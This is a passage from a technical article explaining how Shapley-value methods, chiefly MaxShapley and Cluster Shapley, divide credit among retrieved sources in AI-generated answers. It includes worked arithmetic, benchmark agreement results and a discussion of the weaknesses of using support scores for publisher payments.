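Two texts on the same topic can have similar embeddings but differ in the one fact that matters. The outdated and current price lists, for example, are worth 5 and 10 separately and 8 together, so their exact Shapley values are 1.5 and 6.5. Their embeddings are probably nearly the same, so the program would group them and give each 4. It would never evaluate one without the other, and its results would not show that adding the old list to the current one lowers the total value.

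Product reviews are an easy test for grouping, because most express a general opinion and few contain a decisive fact. Medical guidelines, documentation for different software versions, and news reports from before and after a correction would be harder, and nobody has published a test on them. Evaluating each member of a group alone before splitting the group's score equally is a safeguard that takes little compute. The price lists would score 5 and 10, a large enough difference to justify separating them.

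Equal splitting also makes copying more profitable if a group includes a rival's page. Suppose A's publisher submits an exact copy and the program groups both copies with B. The group is still worth 7.5, but the publisher now owns two of its three documents and gets 5.00 instead of 3.75. Under exact Shapley values, copying raises the publisher's total from 3.67 to 4.50. A diameter small enough to group only the two copies would leave the publisher with 3.67, so for payments it is probably best to group only near-identical texts.

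Ye and Yoganarasimhan describe a variant that estimates the Shapley value of one representative from each group in the original game and gives the other members the same score. This avoids the aggregation term, but it didn't improve the tradeoff between accuracy and computation on the reviews, and it would score the two price lists just as badly.

### How MaxShapley works

MaxShapley has the model answer the question once, with all the sources in the prompt, and never runs it on a subset of them. A second model, which can be smaller, then breaks the answer into key points, each a single fact or reasoning step, and removes redundant or irrelevant points. Next, it scores every source from 0 to 1 for how well it supports each point. The scoring prompt includes a warning that being on the same topic is not enough.

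A subset's value for one key point is the highest support score of any source in the subset. Its total value is the average over the key points:

v(S) = average over all key points of [ highest support score among the sources in S ]

Patel and colleagues chose this form because sources cooperate when they support different points and compete when they support the same one.

By additivity, a source's Shapley value is the average of its Shapley values for the separate key points, so it is enough to solve the game for one point. Take three sources with support scores of 2, 5 and 9, on a scale of 0 to 10 to keep the arithmetic simple. The full set is worth 9. Cut those 9 points into layers at the sources' scores:

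| Layer | Points | Sources that reach it | Share for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 2 | all three | 0.67 |
| 2 to 5 | 3 | the second and third | 1.50 |
| 5 to 9 | 4 | only the third | 4.00 |

Each layer is a separate game in which a subset earns all the layer's points if it contains at least one source that reaches the layer. The sources that reach the layer are interchangeable, so by symmetry they share its points equally. The others are null players and get nothing. Adding each source's shares across the layers gives 0.67, 2.17 and 6.17, which sum to 9.

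Averaging over random orders gives the same result. The third source adds 9 if it comes first (probability 1/3), 7 if only the first source is ahead of it (1/6), and 4 if the second source is ahead of it (1/2). Its average contribution is 3 + 1.17 + 2 = 6.17.

For n sources, sort the scores from lowest to highest as a(1) to a(n), and let a(0) be 0. The source in place k gets:

φ(k) = sum over j from 1 to k of [ a(j) − a(j − 1) ] / (n − j + 1)

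After sorting the sources, a program can compute every score in one pass, because each source's score is the previous source's score plus its share of one more layer.

Scoring the support takes the most computation, which grows only in proportion to the number of sources. With ten sources and four key points, scoring each pair of source and key point separately takes 40 source readings, compared with 5,120 for exact Shapley calculation without caching.

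The formula is exact, but the judge's scores are coarse. If two pages state the same fact and the judge scores them 0.7 and 1, they receive credit of 0.35 and 0.65, so a modest difference in judged support gives one publisher nearly twice as much credit as the other.

The value function also can't represent a key point that needs two sources at once. Suppose the point is that one company earned more than another, and each company's revenue is in a different report. Either report alone might score 0.3, and the two together would still score 0.3, even though they fully prove the point. Splitting the point into two revenue figures and a comparison would help with the figures but not with the comparison. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that a flat list of key points may not suit answers that depend on complex reasoning.

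### Agreement and token savings

Besides the larger test described earlier, Patel and colleagues report results for 30 questions from each of their three question sets. Two people relabeled the sources by hand because many of the original labels were noisy. The table shows results for a GPT-4.1 model. Agreement with the labels is measured by the Jaccard index, and the last two rows compare the tokens Kernel SHAP needed with those MaxShapley used.

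| | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human labels | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Kendall's tau with exact Shapley | 0.49 or more | 0.49 or more | 0.26 to 0.49 |
| Kernel SHAP tokens for the same label agreement | 8–10 times | 8–10 times | 8–10 times |
| Kernel SHAP tokens for the same tau | 8–11 times | 8–11 times | 3 times |

On MuSiQue, exact Shapley values agreed with the labels somewhat better, at 0.83, and MaxShapley used 6.2% of the tokens. On the other two sets, MaxShapley agreed with the labels better than exact values did, even though its judge, unlike the judge for all the other methods, wasn't given the correct answer. Claude Haiku 3.5 gave notably better agreement than the GPT-4.1 model but took about ten times as long.

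The saving is smaller on MS MARCO because MaxShapley's ranking was further from the exact one there, so Kernel SHAP needed fewer tokens to match it. Unlike Kernel SHAP, MaxShapley can't get closer to the exact ranking with a larger budget. Its scores are already exact for its own value function, and the remaining disagreement comes from the difference between that function and the one used for the exact ranking, and from noise in the grades used to compute the exact values.

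The scores depend a good deal on how the model writes the key points. Leaving out the step that removes redundant points raised agreement with the labels from 0.76 to 0.89 on MuSiQue, but lowered it from 0.83 to 0.81 on HotpotQA and from 0.78 to 0.73 on MS MARCO. On MuSiQue, this change to the prompts affected agreement more than the choice between MaxShapley and exact Shapley values did. Questions that need more steps are also harder. Average agreement was lower on the full MuSiQue set of 2,417 questions, some of which combine three or more facts, than on the hand-labeled sample, but it was still at least 0.70.

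### Support is a better basis for payment than for explanation

MaxShapley uses the Shapley formula to divide credit according to corroborative scores, which measure whether a source supports a claim. It never removes a source, so it provides no evidence about what caused the model to write the answer.

Patel and colleagues defend this choice as a way to pay publishers. Their method doesn't need the model's token probabilities or a correct answer for comparison, and a platform can adapt the judge's criteria. It could conceivably be fast enough for a search engine, whereas exact calculation can take minutes per question. Irrelevant sources score exactly zero, because a source that supports nothing never has the highest score.

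Because MaxShapley scores support, a publisher whose page supports the answer also keeps its credit even if the model learned from its articles in training. The first document of a two-step question gets a larger share of the credit too. In the example about the actor's salary, one key point would be that Lyra Vael is the most popular actor and another would be Vael's salary. If each document fully supports only its own point, each gets half the credit, whereas the assumed log-probabilities gave the first document 4.5 points and the second 15.5.

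The method has weaknesses even for payments. Judge models tend to favor text written by language models, so machine-written pages might earn more than human ones. Patel and colleagues have not tested it against publishers who try to game the scores. Publishers can do so by copying their own pages. If the publisher of the source that scored 5 in the example adds an exact copy, that publisher's total rises from 2.17 to 3.00.

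Others question whether Shapley values are the right way to divide the money. *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* proposes the least core, a division that minimizes the largest shortfall of any group of creators, where a shortfall is how much less the group receives than it could earn on its own. In the three-document example, this gives A and B 3.5 each and C 3. A and B each fall 2.5 short of the 6 that either is worth alone, and no other division has a smaller maximum shortfall. Under Shapley values, the largest shortfall is 2.67, for A and C together or B and C together. Like Cluster Shapley and MaxShapley, the paper uses approximation to keep the calculation manageable.

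MaxShapley is poorly suited to explaining a model because it has the same limits as other corroborative methods. A page that names the capital of Germany gets full credit even if the model answered "Berlin" from memory, and a document that the model misread gets nothing for the error it caused. Scores can't be negative, so a page that distracted the model from a better answer looks the same as one it ignored. MaxShapley can trace an error only when the answer repeats a false statement from a source, and even then the model might already have learned the statement in training. Its scoring step is also a support check, and in tests by Abbas and colleagues, this kind of check did no better than chance at detecting claims made from memory.
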